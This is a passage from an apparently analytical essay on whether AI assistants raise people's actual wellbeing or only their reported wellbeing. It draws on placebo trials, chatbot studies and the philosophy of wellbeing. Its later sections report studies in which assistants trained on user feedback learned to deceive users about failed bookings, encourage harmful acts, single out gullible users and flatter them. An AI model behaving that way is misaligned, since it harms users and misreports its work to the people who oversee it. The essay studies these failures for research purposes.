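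The trial was too small to show that ketamine works only because people notice it. The estimated benefit was about six points on a 60-point scale, but the margin of error ran from a large benefit to slight harm. The anaesthetic may also have interfered with the ketamine or relieved depression on its own. Because no group had surgery without an infusion, the trial cannot separate the effect of hope from the effects of the surgery, the care or the passing of time.

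Trials can instead use a placebo with noticeable effects of its own. Ana Jelovac and colleagues (2025) gave depressed hospital patients repeated infusions of either ketamine or midazolam, a sedative. Most patients and assessors still guessed the treatment correctly, but ketamine did not do significantly better than midazolam. So patients who know what they are getting don't always report a larger benefit, perhaps because hospital care was already helping both groups.

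Trials can check whether blinding worked by asking patients to guess which treatment they received, but Webster and colleagues describe a debate about whether trials should do this. A patient who feels much better may conclude that they had the real drug, so a correct guess may result from the benefit rather than cause it.

### Trials of therapeutic chatbots

Users of a wellbeing chatbot always know they are using it, and the best-known trials have compared them with people waiting for access. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger drop than people on the waiting list reported.

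Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, ran a similar trial of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot talks with users about their mood and suggests activities. They randomised 486 students at three American colleges to the app or to a waiting list for six weeks. Students on the waiting list kept whatever support their college already offered. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also gained more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Changes in negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

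A waiting list controls for the passing of time, exam season and the effect of filling in questionnaires, but not for knowing that one has been given something. The students in the treatment group had heard that Flourish was a "free, science-based well-being app", while the others got no app. The equivalent in the asthma trial is albuterol versus no treatment, the only comparison that combines the effects of the drug, of patients' hopes and of how they answer questions. That difference was 29 points, and the placebo inhaler alone produced 24 of them.

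Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of perceived support or of students' ideas about what the researchers wanted. They point out that in open-ended comments 58% of participants described improvements in their overall wellbeing. But these are self-reports too, from the same unblinded students, so they could contain the same offset. (Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The researchers who collected the data had no such ties.)

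The mixed results count slightly against a general wish to please, which might also have improved the answers about anxiety and stress. But Flourish concentrates on positive feelings. Sunnie encourages users to notice and savour good experiences, and the app summarises their moods every week. This could make students happier, but it could also teach them to recall more good moments when a questionnaire asks about the past few days, or to rate the same moments higher.

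### What a sham chatbot would need

A placebo inhaler is easy to design because everyone agrees that albuterol is the active ingredient. To design a sham chatbot, researchers would first have to decide what the chatbot's active ingredient is. If it is a therapy technique, such as helping users to question a gloomy thought, the sham would need the same name, appearance, warmth and number of messages, without the technique. The sham would also have to be convincing. Researchers could check this as Wechsler and colleagues did, by asking participants whether they think they received the real treatment.

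If warmth and attention are part of the treatment, a sham chatbot that keeps them removes too little. It would give users much of the benefit, and the small difference between the groups would make the real chatbot look useless. A cold or clumsy sham removes too much, because users would soon notice and the trial would be unblinded. A chatbot that chats pleasantly about films might be a reasonable compromise for some purposes. The choice of sham determines which part of the real chatbot's effect the trial measures.

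Human therapists always know whether they are giving the real therapy, but software can assign and deliver the therapeutic or sham chatbot without any staff knowing which user has which. Researchers could also tell some users of each version that it is therapeutic and others that it is an ordinary chatbot. This would show how much belief affects users' reports and whether it affects them equally for both versions, but not whether belief made users feel better or only made them say they did.

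Yonis and colleagues recommend adding measures that a blinded assessor can take, such as a walking test or hospital admissions. Wellbeing tools could record sleep or how often users see their friends. Such measures can show that a report is inaccurate but, like the breathing test, they could all stay the same while a person's wellbeing improved.

### Believing in the AI

Experiments have varied what people believe about an AI while keeping the AI the same. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Thomas Kosch and colleagues (2023) gave people word puzzles and told them an adaptive AI would help, although there was no such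 AI. People who believed they had the AI's help expected to do better, and still held that expectation after they had finished.

These are ratings of a chatbot or of one's own performance. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to wellbeing. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people received supportive replies written by an AI but labelled as written by either an AI or a human. When people thought a human had written the replies, they found them more empathetic and supportive and reported better feelings. The label could have changed how people rated the replies without changing how they felt. But it seems at least as likely that people really were more comforted because they believed, wrongly, that another person had taken trouble over them.

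## Do gains count when they come from changed beliefs?

An assistant can raise a user's wellbeing report by changing only what the user thinks. Suppose a poor sleeper is convinced they get three hours a night. The assistant might show them a sensor record showing six, replacing a false belief with a true one. It might tell them the comforting falsehood from action (c), that sleep this poor doesn't affect health. Or it might offer no new facts but change how they weigh the ones they have, by persuading them that being tired some days matters less than they thought.

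If B includes judgments about what matters, all of these changes begin with A→B and can then reach the report in two ways. Along A→B→W→R, the user worries less at night, enjoys the day more and says so. Along A→B→M→R, or A→B→R for short, which uses the arrow from B to M that the simple graph left out, the belief changes only the standard by which the user answers. Someone who learns that their friends sleep even worse may call the same life a 7 instead of a 6. Whether the belief is true doesn't determine which route it takes, because a lie can make someone feel better for months and an accurate comparison with unlucky friends can inflate an answer.

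Of the 1.2 that (c) added to the report, 0.3 was reporting offset and gets no credit. The dispute is about the other 0.9, which is how much better the user feels.

### Colleagues' pay and neighbours' tax returns

Beliefs alone can change satisfaction a good deal. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any California state employee. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, without changing anyone's pay. A few days later they surveyed all employees and matched 6,411 replies to payroll records. The e-mail raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to almost half, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

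Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction with job and pay by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. People above the median showed no significant change. The drop in satisfaction is an average that includes many people who ignored the e-mail or already knew the site. If the whole effect came from the extra 28% who visited because of the e-mail, their satisfaction fell by about 0.36 standard deviations.

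The direction of the effect wasn't obvious beforehand. Card and colleagues set out a model in which learning that coworkers earn more can raise satisfaction, because people take it as good news about their own future pay, but the low-paid staff evidently took it as bad news.

Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the e-mail made people slightly less likely to answer. The researchers also sent some staff a placebo e-mail about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. It reduced the response rate by a similar amount, so the news about colleagues' pay probably didn't cause the drop.

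It is harder to tell whether the low-paid staff felt worse or only answered by a new standard, since a question about satisfaction with one's salary invites comparison. The answers about job hunting suggest that more changed than how staff used the scale. Card and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the worst-paid quarter became more likely to leave, which a different reading of the questionnaire would not explain.

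For happiness and life satisfaction as a whole, the best evidence comes from Norway, whose tax records became easy to search online in 2001. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the life-satisfaction gap by 21%. The study had no random assignment, so it relies on comparisons, such as between people with better and worse internet access. It also isolates the effect of changed beliefs less well, because neighbours could look people up too and may have treated them differently once they knew what they earned.

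### When changing beliefs is the treatment

Cognitive therapy changes beliefs on purpose. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed it in the 1960s. He thought that depressed people have persistently gloomy and often inaccurate thoughts about themselves, the world and the future. Therapist and patient treat such a thought as a hypothesis and test it against evidence. A patient who is sure their colleagues despise them might write down how those colleagues behaved last week.

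Pim Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) reviewed 409 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that it beat control conditions by 0.79 standard deviations. Many of the controls were waiting lists or usual care, so this figure has the same weakness as the chatbot trial results. Still, hardly anyone considers a recovery suspect because it came from changed beliefs.

Some gloomy thoughts are accurate, so therapy can't always work by replacing false beliefs with true ones, which is the usual explanation of how it helps. When a marriage really has ended, for instance, the therapist works on what the patient makes of that fact. It's also uncertain whether the change in beliefs is what makes patients better. Neil Jacobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 depressed patients to full cognitive therapy or to parts of it. Patients who only got help with becoming more active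 improved as much as those who also worked on their thoughts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changes in how people live, along A→W, with the new beliefs following.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against counting every improvement in how someone feels is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, which imagines a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do things, be a certain sort of person, and be in contact with something that other people did not construct.

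Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 with a more ordinary case that is also closer to (c). Few parents would wish their children a life full of satisfactions that rested on undetected deceptions, with critics who only pretend to admire their work and a partner who is secretly unfaithful. The deceived person feels pleasure because they believe they are admired, but they want to actually be admired, and they aren't.

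Most people refuse the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But they may have had reasons other than valuing reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to risk aversion and status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the case. Participants imagined learning that they had been in a machine all along and chose whether to leave. When real life meant being in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. The samples were small, with only 24 people in the prison version, and leaving also meant giving up everyone they knew. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*,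 describes a similar choice in which the person discovers that nearly all their friends and family are also in machines or don't exist. Someone who goes back to them may do so out of attachment as much as habit.

To reduce bias toward the familiar, Weijers then asked students to choose between the machine and real life for a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. A small majority (54.5%) chose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that these students might value reality but value a great deal of extra pleasure more. In Rowland's own version, the two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

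The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this study as badly flawed because it didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choice and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

These results fit together if most people care somewhat about reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. People also accept pleasure more readily when it doesn't involve a false picture of the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that improves how people feel without altering what they perceive, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A majority can still be wrong about what is good for people.

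### The hedonist's reply

Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman does not involve the tank or the electrodes. Two men die content, each believing that his wife loved him, his children adored him, the community respected him and his business was sound. One was right, but the other's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm. Most people think the deceived man's life went worse, but a hedonist has to say that the two men's lives went equally well for them, because their experiences were identical.

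*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) argues that the case is set up to favour the honest life. Both lives are equally pleasant, so choosing the honest one sacrifices no pleasure. Anyone less than completely certain of hedonism should therefore choose the honest life to be safe, just as someone who thinks only truth, beauty and friendship matter should still prefer a happy life with those goods to a miserable one. The choice then shows a little doubt about hedonism but gives no reason to think it false.

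Readers also struggle to accept that the experiences are identical. An unfaithful wife's hugs would probably lack some tenderness, and readers who know about the affair can't react as if they didn't. The man's family has treated him badly, but that is a moral complaint about them, and a person can be wronged without being worse off.

Weijers offers a fairer test. Jenny, a firm atheist, loves discussing religion with her husband Fred, who she thinks agrees with her. Fred has secretly become religious. He keeps up the conversations because she enjoys them, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. She dies without finding out, and her life was happier than it would have been if he had never converted. It is much less obvious that the deception made Jenny's life worse.

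Besides explaining away intuitions, hedonists can argue for their view from the experience requirement, which holds that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects their experience. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble considers this the right motivation for hedonism. If the affair never affected the businessman's experience, it is hard to say when or how it harmed him.

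A hedonist can also explain why people care about truth, since false beliefs usually reduce pleasure in the end. The user in (c) might put off seeing a doctor, or discover the lie and stop trusting the assistant. Hedonists can count these losses and condemn the lie as wrong, while denying that the falsehood itself makes the user worse off.

This reply seriously weakens the businessman example as a knockdown argument. It does less to establish hedonism, because anyone who sides with Nozick will reject the experience requirement from the start. The argument from uncertainty is also awkward for the hedonist, because it applies to reward design too. If a reasonable person should choose the honest life to be on the safe side, then someone who is designing a reward and isn't sure which theory of wellbeing is right should, other things being equal, prefer gains that involve no deception.

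### Informed satisfaction and adapted wants

Sumner takes a position between Nozick and the hedonist. On Sumner's life-satisfaction theory, a person's satisfaction counts only if it is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction can be informed even if some of the person's beliefs are false, but a false belief matters if learning the truth would change how they feel about their life. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner discusses a woman who discovers that her devoted partner was a con man. She may decide that her happy months with him were worth nothing, or she may be glad to have had them, and Sumner leaves the verdict to her. The businessman would almost certainly have been appalled to learn the truth, so his satisfaction fails the test. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, sets a stricter condition, that wellbeing requires happiness worth having.

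Autonomy matters most when a person has the facts right and has changed how they weigh them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes because an option is out of reach and the person doesn't notice the change. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

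Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a poor region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them about their situation. They then became much more discontented and began to press local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme would have looked harmful if it had been judged by its immediate effect on satisfaction.

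Adapted preferences are not necessarily suspect. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people too readily dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as mere adaptation. Nearly everyone's wants have been shaped by what was possible for them, and someone who takes up new goals after an injury may have learned something about what is worth doing. Elster's contrast helps here, but the case of an assistant talking a user into expecting less falls between its two sides, because the user took part in the conversation, perhaps without knowing its purpose.

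### Positive illusions

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that most mentally healthy people rate themselves too highly, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future, and that these illusions help them to be happy, care about others and work productively. If they are right, refusing to count gains from false beliefs would exclude part of ordinary good mental health.

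Critics challenged Taylor and Brown's evidence. Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder (1995) compared how people described themselves with how others assessed them, and found that those with inflated self-images tended to have poor social skills and other signs of maladjustment. Taylor and Brown had also cited experiments in which depressed people judged how much control they had more accurately than others did. Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) failed to reproduce that result.

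Another problem is that people who like to present a rosy picture will do so on questionnaires about both their abilities and their happiness. The two will then correlate even if illusions about their abilities do nothing for how they feel. Jonathan Shedler, Martin Mayman and Melvin Manis (1993) studied people who scored as healthy on standard questionnaires but whom a clinician judged to be distressed. Under stress in the laboratory, their hearts reacted more strongly than those of either the genuinely healthy or the openly distressed. Mild optimism may well be good for people, but correlations between questionnaires are weak support for having an assistant produce it.

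### Three rules for credit

The arguments above lead to three possible rules for deciding which gains to credit to an assistant. The truth rule counts only gains from true beliefs. The endorsement rule counts gains that the person would endorse if told how they came about. The felt-improvement rule counts any gain in how the person feels, whatever its source.

An invented therapy case shows how they differ. A patient believes that one failed project proved them incompetent. After cognitive therapy, they feel better by 1.0. Of this, 0.4 comes from learning that their colleagues think well of their work, 0.3 from expecting the next project to go better than the odds justify, and 0.3 from no longer judging their life by their work.

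| Rule | Credit for (c), the comforting falsehood | Credit for the therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.4, plus 0.3 if changed priorities count |
| Endorsement | 0 or 0.9, depending on the user | 1.0 if the recovered patient decides |
| Felt improvement | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Under the truth rule, the therapist gets no credit for the patient's optimism, though few therapists would want to correct it. The rule also doesn't clearly apply to the patient's new priorities, which are neither true nor false. Even in (c), giving no credit is harder to defend than it looks, because worry about sleep helps to keep people awake. A user who believes the falsehood may really start to sleep better, and a defender of the rule must refuse credit for the extra sleep.

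An assistant can also exploit a loophole by choosing which truths to tell. If it is rewarded for welcome truths and penalized for unwelcome ones, it will do best by never mentioning the pay website to anyone in the lower half. Ignoring losses from true beliefs would remove that incentive, but the assistant could then tell people hurtful truths without penalty.

The endorsement rule is closest to Sumner's view. Most users would presumably object to (c) once they knew about the lie. But if a user didn't mind the lie and said they were glad of the rest, the rule would count (c) as an achievement worth 0.9. An assistant that could predict which users would forgive it would then have a reason to lie to them. Nobody can run the test by asking the user, because telling them that the belief is false would usually destroy it.

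It also matters whether people endorse a change in their beliefs before or after it happens. Before therapy, a severely depressed patient might dismiss any future hopefulness as self-deception. After therapy they would approve of it, but the therapy has changed how they judge. If the later judgment counts, an assistant can earn credit by changing what people approve of, and a user it has talked into low expectations may endorse those too. If the earlier judgment counts, a patient's depression can stop their recovery from counting as a gain.

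The felt-improvement rule avoids these puzzles and is the natural choice for a hedonist. It scores the falsehood at 0.9 and fixing the sleep problem at 1.0, so a slightly more soothing lie, worth 1.1, would score higher than the cure. A hedonist can reply that such lies usually do harm later, but when no harm follows, they have to rank the lie above the cure. A therapist who left the patient with groundless confidence would also score higher than one who left them with an accurate but slightly less cheerful view.

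A designer doesn't have to credit the assistant for every gain in wellbeing, though. A company can refuse to pay a bonus on sales made by fraud without denying that the sales took place. Similarly, a designer could accept that (c) makes the user better off and still give the assistant no credit for it. A hedonist could agree, since rewarding lies would encourage more harmful ones. Denying credit for lies addresses (c) and most deliberate deception, but not cases where an assistant persuades someone to want less from life, because the assistant may have told them nothing false.

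## Do AI systems move reports more than wellbeing?

An AI system trained on people's answers changes with each round of training towards whatever makes the answers more favourable, whereas a placebo inhaler stays the same whatever patients say about it. Experiments have shown that training a system on people's ratings of its replies can lead it to manipulate them. Such a rating covers less than a wellbeing report does, and people can like advice that harms them. The evidence on wellbeing reports is less direct. Researchers have given people different assistants, or taken their assistants away, and then asked how they were, but none of these studies used the answers to train the assistant.

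### Training on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to please simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the assistant to reply more as it had in the highest-rated ones and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this with the updated assistant until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and started from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

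| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error in the booking tool, which the user couldn't see | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
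| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the risky-choice setting. Researchers call this feedback tampering, which means influencing the people or data that supply feedback so that the feedback no longer measures what it was meant to.

The booking case is the clearest, because the rating rises when the user believes there is a ticket, although there is none. In the risky-choice case, the simulated user does enjoy the cigarette, so the good rating is accurate about the moment and misleading only about the longer run. Neither case can show how much a reply helps or harms anyone, because simulated users have no wellbeing. In terms of the graph, these experiments test how an agent responds when it is rewarded for influencing the report (A→R), but they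 don't include wellbeing (W).

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Real people in therapy often prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues didn't want their result to depend on every user being easy to exploit. They split the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group's background text implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rated encouragement to do harm highly. The other group came across as independent. Even when the gullible group made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

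Checks that look at averages would miss this. The assistant trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Averages of wellbeing reports would have the same weakness. If an assistant inflated the answers of 2% of its users by five points on the life-satisfaction scale, the average would rise by only 0.1 points.

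The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the assistant's scores on the public tests. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped inventing bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. A filter like this might stop the comforting falsehood in the sleep example. It would be less likely to stop the compliment before the questionnaire, because a compliment is harmless by itself.

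In one test, the assistant wrote out its reasoning before replying, and in that reasoning it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An assistant's stated concern for its users is therefore poor evidence that it is helping them. The test doesn't show that the assistant had a plan, because written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what produces a reply.

These were small models even in 2024, though the same thing happened with a model about three times as large. The team also tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. A wellbeing follow-up weeks after a conversation would involve a much longer delay, and we can infer little from these experiments about how quickly an assistant would learn to optimise for it.

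### Approval from real people

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with human evaluators and questions that had known answers. After a standard form of feedback-based training, a model became better at convincing people that its answers were right, but it didn't get more of them right. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. The answer key served the same purpose as the motion sensor in the study of sitting and movement, by showing that the evaluators' approval rose while the model's accuracy did not.

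In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

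Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed people's theories that others were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic estimated that severe cases occurred in only 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

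Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating collected straight after the reply would have missed that regret. But the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the tool flagged potential harm, which in most cases nobody could confirm. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, people may also simply like handing over decisions. The study shows a worrying relationship between A and R in ordinary use, but it doesn't show what happened to W.

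### A month with a warmer or colder assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on wellbeing itself. The researchers varied how much Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences and showing a personal interest. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal, so they could set the dose from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that users noticed the difference and that the replies stayed coherent.

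The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, and randomised them in three ways. Each person got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional and personal topics or debates about British policy, and a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who started the conversations, 1,820 reached the last session. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

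People rated the AI after every conversation and their attachment to it every week. Those with emotional topics also marked their mood on a grid before and after each conversation. At the start and end of the month, everyone filled in standard questionnaires, including the WHO-5, on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the questionnaire results into a score for emotional health and a score for social health. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones.

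| What people reported | When | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful the AI was | After each conversation | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood | Before and after each conversation | +2.53 percentage points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end of the month | +5.8 points |
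| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | Start and end of the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The health results are fairly precise. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which leaves room for only a very small effect, and the interval for social health runs from −0.02 to 0.10. But these results compare two kinds of AI, so they show no discernible effect of a month of warmth but don't measure the effect of a month of AI use. To study use itself, Kirk and colleagues compared people who had a month of conversations with people who had a single session. Those who talked about their feelings for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who debated policy did somewhat better. The researchers did not randomise people between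 the two trials, so this comparison is weaker. Within the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The mood grid and the health questionnaires cover different periods, so the table doesn't show that a warm AI improves the report without changing wellbeing. If the gain of 2.53 points is entirely real but lasts only an hour, and conversations happen on five days a week, it raises average mood across the week's waking hours (16 a day) by about 0.11 points. No questionnaire about the past two weeks would detect a change that small. A hedonist would still count the brief improvement in mood as a gain in wellbeing.

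Some of the 2.53 could still be reporting offset. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial avoids the main weakness of comparing a chatbot with a waiting list. But people could tell whether their AI was friendly, and they may have marked the grid more generously after a friendly chat. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between doses of −1.5 and +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. A third possibility is the route through beliefs, A→B→W→R. A month with a warm AI made people more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, by about five points out of 100, and some may have felt better because they thought someone was listening. Random assignment shows that the AI's manner caused the difference in reports, but not how much each route contributed.

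Besides asking questions, the researchers measured one behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who did had also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending, which suggests that those reports reflected more than how people used the scale. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm AI but also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold AIs did not differ significantly on average. The choice to say goodbye measures attachment, which can grow without wellbeing improving. The researchers found that 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less, and they estimate that a warm AI adds one such person for every 23 who use it.

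The dates in the table matter most to a designer, because rewarding an assistant for mood straight after a conversation would push it to become warmer, while rewarding it for the month-end questionnaires would have almost no such effect. The warm AI's lead over the cold one in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people had come to like the cold one better. Commercial models may already have moved in the direction that quick ratings favour. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model's behaviour matched a dose of about 0.3, close to the 0.5 that people found most appealing.

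### Voice, text and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. The outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, all of which the MIT Media Lab calls "self-reported psychosocial states".

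At the end of the trial, participants across the groups were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. This pattern would appear if an assistant comforted people while their social life shrank, or if it led them to expect less company and to answer the loneliness questions by that lower standard. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

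The comparisons between groups are more reliable, though the differences are tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for the two voices were −0.04 and −0.03 relative to text, and personal conversations were 0.03 higher than open-ended ones. These estimates adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day, which is questionable because the assigned format affected that time. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time can therefore remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

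People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, but nobody had assigned them to use it longer. Someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more, in which case W would affect the amount of use and the chatbot would not have caused the loneliness.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of giving up AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

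Two weeks without AI reduced reported loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it. People also reported more social support and more meetings in person. In a follow-up two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing didn't change significantly at either point.

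Taking the assistant away tests the effect of A on R by every route at once. It also limits one kind of offset, because an assistant that people aren't using can't flatter them just before a questionnaire. But it introduces another, because participants knew that they had given up AI, and many people expect time away from a screen to make them more sociable. The control group abstained for a day partly to reduce such effects, but this can't remove them entirely, since a fortnight creates stronger expectations than a day. The group that abstained for a fortnight also received a bonus of up to $80, against less than $6 for the others. As in the Flourish trial, though, the mixed results are slight evidence against a general wish to please.

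Reporting how many people you met takes less judgment than reporting how lonely you feel, so the rise in meetings makes a real change more plausible. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This would be an effect along A→W, because asking the assistant replaces a conversation with another person. A thumbs-up for a good recipe would not reflect the loss of that conversation.

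The evidence for this is modest. The main loneliness result has a p-value of 0.028, but Zhao and colleagues also tested emotional state and did not correct for multiple tests. A simple correction for two tests would put the p-value just over the usual threshold. Dropout was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), although a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Everyone in the study had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most.

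### Claude users over six months

Anthropic's study of its own users was observational. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of how they had used Claude. The survey covered life satisfaction, feeling capable, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% said that life was going well or very well, a share similar to that of the general public. People who used AI deliberately tended to report higher wellbeing, while time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to wellbeing.

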